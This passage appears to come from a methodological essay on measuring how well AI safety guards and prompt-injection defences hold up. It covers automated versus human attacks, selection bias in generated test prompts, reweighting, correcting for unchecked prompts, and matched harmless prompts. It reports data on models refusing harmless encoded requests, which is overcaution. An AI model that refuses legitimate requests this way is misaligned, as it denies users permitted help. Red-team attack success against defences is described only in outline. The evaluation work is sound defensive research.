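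The search could adapt and had a far larger budget than the template, so the table does not show how much each advantage contributed. Both are reasonable in a worst-case test because a real attacker could have them too.

Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the test procedure from each defence's original paper, so the tasks and success criteria varied, and the rates can't be used to rank all 12 defences. They warn against comparing the numbers and make the narrower claim that the original evaluations were misleading. They add that no experiment can prove a defence robust. A failure to break one is stronger evidence of robustness if the testers tried hard.

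Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the human result combines the efforts of up to several hundred people, and the search had one run per scenario. The researchers expect that the search would improve a lot with several independent runs.

Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, while the other two participants succeeded in fewer than the search did.

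Nasr and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Participants in an open competition range from experts to beginners, so an average over all of them understates what a skilled attacker can do. The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort because a human attempt takes much longer to write than an automated one. People also spend more time on some scenarios than others.

The competition's figures show how misleading a rate per attempt can be. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% with it. The rate was higher with this defence for five of the six models on that task. The detector seems unlikely to have made the agents so much easier to attack.

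One possible explanation is that the competition gave more points for shorter successful prompts, so anyone who had found a working attack had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it. The share of successful submissions would then depend partly on how long people kept shortening their prompts. Different people may also have attempted the two versions of the task. Nasr and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

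### Which prompts each claim needs

The prompts a test should use depend on the claim it has to support. The table below has two rows for ranking systems, because a system that fails less often in ordinary use may be worse at resisting a determined attacker.

| Claim | Prompts needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | Any prompt that causes it | Someone confirms that the response is harmful |
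| The system fails at a certain rate in typical use | A random sample from the reference distribution, or a sample reweighted to match it | Correct labels, known judging errors, and as many tries as real users make |
| An attacker with a certain budget succeeds at a certain rate | Requests covering the harms of concern, with attacks developed against this system by the strongest attackers available | Stated limits on access, time and tries; the result is a lower bound |
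| One system is safer than another in typical use | The same reference distribution for both, or a lead on every kind of prompt in it | The same counting rule and equal judging errors |
| One system is safer than another against determined attackers | The same harmful goals for both, with attacks developed separately against each | Equally skilled attackers, equal budgets, the same counting rule and equal judging errors |

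## How can the shift be detected and corrected?

A tester can often correct a catch rate measured on unrepresentative prompts, but the correction needs information that the finished test set doesn't contain, such as which requests the generator refused and which prompts the filters rejected.

### Recording what the pipeline loses

The record should have a row for every candidate prompt, including those that never reach the test. Each row needs the original request and its harm category, the generator and its version, the generator's output (even if it is a refusal), and every filter's score and decision. The tester can then count losses by category. In this invented example, a pipeline starts with 100 requests in each of two categories:

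| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refused by the generator | 2 | 35 |
| Rejected by a filter | 28 | 40 |
| In the test set | 70 | 25 |

Fraud makes up 74% of the finished set, and a tester cannot tell from the set alone that the split was originally even. With the record, the tester can restore the balance by weighting each fraud prompt by about 1.4 and each weapons prompt by 4. This assumes that the 25 surviving weapons prompts resemble the 75 lost ones, which is doubtful if the generator refused the most explicit requests.

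In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe twelve measurement defects they found while studying how models respond to encoded prompts. In one, the software stored "could not measure" as "false", so a failed measurement looked like a fact about the model. In another, a tested and documented screening step never ran because nobody had connected it to the program that ran the experiments. Six of the twelve defects made models look safer than they were. The team had also kept the verdicts on individual prompts for only one of three conditions, so they couldn't compare the same prompts across conditions and had to report wider margins of error.

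### Checks by people who can't see the source

People still have to read some of the prompts to find out whether they are harmful. They should read a random sample of both the kept and the rejected prompts, without knowing which is which or who wrote them. A reviewer who knows a filter accepted a prompt may be inclined to agree. Mixing in human-written prompts helps hide the source, though a generator's style may still reveal it.

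Reviewers should decide whether a rewritten prompt is harmful before they see the original request. Otherwise they may read the original's intent into a vague rewrite. They can then compare the two texts to check whether the rewrite asks for the same thing, which also catches drift to another harmful topic.

If a third of the rewrites are harmless, a random sample of 200 will estimate that share with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. A tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels with prediction-powered inference, which the textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab explains. A model labels every prompt, and people label a random sample to measure the model's average error. Suppose the model classifies 80% of 10,000 rewrites as harmful. In a random sample of 300, the model classifies 79% as harmful, while people classify 67% as harmful. The model's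 figure is 12 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 80 − 12 = 68%.

Having people check the kept prompts and a model check the rejected ones would be a mistake, because the people and the model may define harm differently. Medical researchers call this differential verification. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who tested negative a follow-up phone call, but 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used only the X-rays and corrected for the missing ones, the share of patients testing negative who had no fracture fell below the 97% needed to rely on the test.

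### Can a classifier tell the test prompts from the reference prompts?

A tester who has a sample from the reference distribution can use a classifier to check whether the test prompts look different. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split both sets in half, train a classifier on the first halves to tell the sets apart, and test it on the second halves. If the sets are equal in size and come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 200 held-out prompts, accuracy above about 57% would be unlikely by chance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls this method the classifier two-sample test and describes it as widely used. If the prompts are used to measure a catch rate, both sets should contain only harmful prompts, because otherwise the classifier may tell them apart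 simply by recognising harm.

High classifier accuracy shows that the sets differ, but not how much the difference affects the catch rate. If a generator ends every prompt with a full stop and real attackers never do, the classifier could be right every time, but that difference wouldn't affect a guard that ignores punctuation. Now suppose the human and model-written mixes from the earlier invented example differ only in their shares of blunt, disguised and indirect requests. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 75% of the time, yet the catch rate differs by 21.5 points.

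Real data show the same mismatch. The classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* identified the source dataset almost every time, but the guard's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset fell by anywhere from about 1 to 25 points.

To find out whether a difference matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new distribution. For a guard, this means taking the real attacks that look least like the test prompts, confirming that they are harmful, and counting how many the guard catches. A low count is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't estimate the overall catch rate, because the tester picked the most unusual attacks.

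The guard's scores may be a better signal than the text. Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing a trained classifier's outputs detected shifts best across the image datasets they studied. If punctuation didn't affect the guard's scores, it wouldn't affect a comparison of them. But the comparison could also miss a real shift, since two very different sets of prompts can receive similar scores. Rabanser and colleagues also don't offer their method as a defence against adversaries. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests for harmful shifts more directly, by training new classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. If they can disagree easily, the original's predictions on the new data are probably unreliable.

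### Reweighting the results

When the tester knows how the mixes differ, the simplest correction is to give each result a weight:

corrected catch rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the guard flagged prompt i and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ is the prompt's share of the reference distribution divided by its share of the test distribution. If the human mix is the reference, the weights in the earlier example are:

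| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of reference | Weight | Guard catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 70% | 20% | 0.286 | 98% |
| Disguised | 25% | 50% | 2 | 70% |
| Indirect | 5% | 30% | 6 | 40% |

The weights turn the 70/25/5 mix into 20/50/30, and the catch rate falls from 88.1% to the correct 66.6%.

This correction makes the result less precise. In a test of 1,000 prompts, only 50 are indirect, but they now supply 30% of the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

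n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / 2,857 = 350

The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 350 drawn directly from the reference distribution. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 2 points for the uncorrected 88.1%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights language-model results to compare how well models judge their own confidence, typically lost much less information. Its median effective sample size was 90% of the actual one, and only five of its 120 comparisons fell below 50%.

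Some testers cap large weights to make the result more stable. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size in the example rises to 479, but the corrected catch rate becomes 71.3%, almost 5 points too high. Collecting more of the rare prompts would be better. Adding 300 indirect prompts would cut the margin of error from 5 points to about 3.2, while adding 300 more prompts from the same generator in the same proportions would cut it only to 4.4.

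Reweighting can also help compare two guards. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) recommends using the difference between two systems on each item, which can be more precise than estimating two separate scores and subtracting. A tester could run both guards on the same prompts and reweight the differences between their results on each prompt.

All of this depends on three assumptions, and an error in any of them can be larger than the margin of error:

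- **The reference shares are right.** If the true mix is 20/40/40, the catch rate is 63.6%, not 66.6%.
- **The catch rate within each kind is the same in both distributions.** If the guard catches 70% of the generator's disguised requests but only 55% of those that people write, the true rate is 59.1%. The weights can't reveal this.
- **The labels are right.** Suppose 25 of the 50 indirect prompts are harmless and the guard correctly let them all through. It then caught 20 of the 25 harmful ones, or 80%, and the corrected rate should be 78.6%. Those 25 wrong labels change the uncorrected rate by only about 2 points, but the corrected one by 12.

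Dividing prompts into narrower kinds makes the second assumption more plausible but leaves fewer prompts in each. A source classifier can instead give each prompt its own weight. If it was trained on equal numbers of prompts from each source and gives a prompt a 75% chance of coming from the reference set, the weight is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. But a classifier that separates the sets almost perfectly will give a few prompts very large weights, even if it distinguishes the sets only by their use of full stops.

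### When a kind of prompt is missing

Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Suppose the generator never writes indirect requests, and the guard catches 98% of blunt requests and 70% of disguised ones. Those two kinds contribute 0.20 × 98 + 0.50 × 70 = 54.6 points to the catch rate. Indirect requests, which carry the remaining weight of 0.30, could add anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 54.6% to 84.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

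A tester could easily overlook this problem, because software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 would report 78.0%. That figure assumes the guard catches indirect requests at the average rate for the other two kinds. If the tester has good reason to think the guard catches indirect requests no more often than disguised ones, the upper limit falls to 75.6%, below the reported 78.0%.

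*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its results on another, also requires the two sets of prompts to overlap. It treats widely varying weights as a sign that the tester should add prompts or use another method. In the example, even 100 indirect prompts written by people would replace the 30-point range with a margin of error of about 3 points for that part of the catch rate.

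### Correcting for prompts that nobody checked

Filters create a different kind of gap, because the rejected prompts exist but usually have no reliable label. Medical researchers have for decades studied a similar problem called partial verification, in which only some of the patients who take a test get a definitive diagnosis. A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found the resulting bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

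*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example. Doctors scan 500 people for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

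Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who didn't have a biopsy as in those who did. That gives 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

In a red-teaming pipeline, the filter takes the place of the scan and human review takes the place of the biopsy. Suppose a filter keeps 450 of 900 candidates, and people check a random sample of each group:

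| | Kept by the filter | Rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 450 | 450 |
| Checked by people | 150 | 75 |
| Harmful, according to people | 140 | 30 |
| Harmful and caught by the guard | 119 | 12 |

Each checked prompt stands for three kept candidates or six rejected ones. There are therefore about 420 harmful prompts among the kept candidates and 180 among the rejected. The guard's catch rate on all harmful candidates is

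(3 × 119 + 6 × 12) / (3 × 140 + 6 × 30) = 429 / 600 = 71.5%

On the kept prompts alone, it would have been 85%. The same sample shows that the filter kept only 70% of the harmful candidates.

This calculation assumes that, within each group, the checked prompts resemble the unchecked ones. Doctors often can't guarantee this, because they may order a biopsy when other symptoms worry them. As de Groot and colleagues point out, the data can't show whether the assumption holds, because the information needed to test it is missing. Red-teamers can make the assumption true by design by checking a random sample of the rejected prompts.

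The sampling doesn't have to be uniform as long as the tester knows each prompt's chance of selection. A tester might check more prompts near the filter's threshold, then weight each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, tested two new versions of this approach in simulations, and they performed about as well as the Begg and Greenes method. For pipelines with several filters, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to three screening tests. The tester then needs enough checked prompts for each combination of filter decisions.

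The correction becomes unstable when reviewers find very few harmful prompts in the rejected group. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the estimate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. If a filter rejects 100,000 prompts and reviewers find nothing harmful in a sample of 100, the rejected group could still contain about 3,000 harmful prompts.

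When the generator refuses a request, there is no prompt to check. The tester could instead have people write prompts for a random sample of the refused requests, then weight those results to represent all the refusals.

### Matched harmless prompts

Even when the attacks are representative and correctly labeled, a guard can catch most of them by flagging everything in a certain style. Testers can expose this by having the generator that wrote the attacks also write harmless requests in that style, and putting those requests through the same steps as the attacks.

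Zhang and colleagues show why this matters, although they tested how often chatbots refuse and did not test guards. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request in plain text, then in an encoded form with look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters, inside a template that announced the encoding. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
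|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused 99% of the harmful encoded prompts, but it also refused 99% of the harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the prompt asked for. Qwen's refusal rate on the harmful prompts was 8 points lower, but it was far better at distinguishing them from the harmless ones. A test with only harmful encoded prompts would still rank Llama first.

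To separate the effect of the template from that of the characters, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ordinary, readable text inside the same template. Llama refused 83% of these harmless prompts, compared with 10% without the template, so the template alone caused most of its false refusals. Qwen refused 12% with the template and 11% without it.

Tests that use only attack prompts can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of its safety training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmful encoded prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five prompts that could be chance, while refusals of harmless encoded prompts fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the usual measure, refusals of harmful prompts, showed no change or a slight decline.

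These are small models, and the size of the effect depends on the encoding. With a different encoding, Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts and 41% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also take no position on whether models should refuse all encoded text, since few legitimate users send it. A guard's developer could reasonably defend flagging all encoded text for the same reason, but flagging it all doesn't show that the guard can recognise a harmful request inside.

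Producing matched prompts in large numbers seems feasible. To train a guard, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had 74 open models write pairs of texts, each with a risky text and a harmless one that shares its surface features. For testing, people would need to check a sample of the harmless texts. The tester should also keep harmless prompts that look harmful, since those reveal the problem.

### Where the reference distribution comes from

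Reweighting requires a reference distribution, and every available source has gaps. Real traffic is the obvious choice for a claim about ordinary use, but little of it is public. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in what users ask were associated with worse performance, but the scarcity of real prompts with date and user information limited the study. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes even the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured.

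A company can use its own logs, but if its staff review only the messages that the guard flagged, the attacks they find will make the guard look too good. This is the most difficult form of partial verification. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages will contain about one harmful message. Checking more of the messages that scored just below the guard's threshold would help, with weights to correct for the extra sampling. Even then, the attacks in the logs come only from people who chose to attack that product with its current safeguards.

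Incident reports cover attacks that someone noticed and considered worth reporting, so successful attacks are probably overrepresented. The reports are more useful for discovering kinds of attack than for estimating how common each kind is. Expert threat models can include attacks that nobody has tried yet, but the share they assign to each kind is a guess. A tester can allow for this by reporting the catch rate under several mixes. If experts expected 10% blunt, 40% disguised and 50% indirect requests, the catch rate in the example would be 57.8%.

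Future attackers may send prompts unlike those from any of these sources. If they learn that indirect requests work best, they will send more of them, and the guard's catch rate will fall towards 40% without any change in the guard. They may also invent a kind of request that the guard catches even less often. Kaur lists three things a safety test needs: enough prompts, prompts that represent real use, and results that hold beyond the prompts tested. Collecting more prompts from the same source provides only the first.

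### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a rate, and often correct it themselves, if the report includes:

- the claim that the rate is meant to support, and the source and date of the reference distribution
- the people or models that wrote, rewrote, filtered and judged the prompts, with model versions and instructions
- the number of requests lost at each step in each category of harm, with refusals counted separately
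- the number of kept and rejected prompts that people checked, how they chose them, and how often reviewers disagreed
- the result and number of prompts for each kind of request, and any kinds that are missing
- the overall rate before and after reweighting, with the weights and the effective sample size
- the false positive rate on matched harmless prompts and on ordinary traffic
- the number of tries per request and the judge's measured error rates
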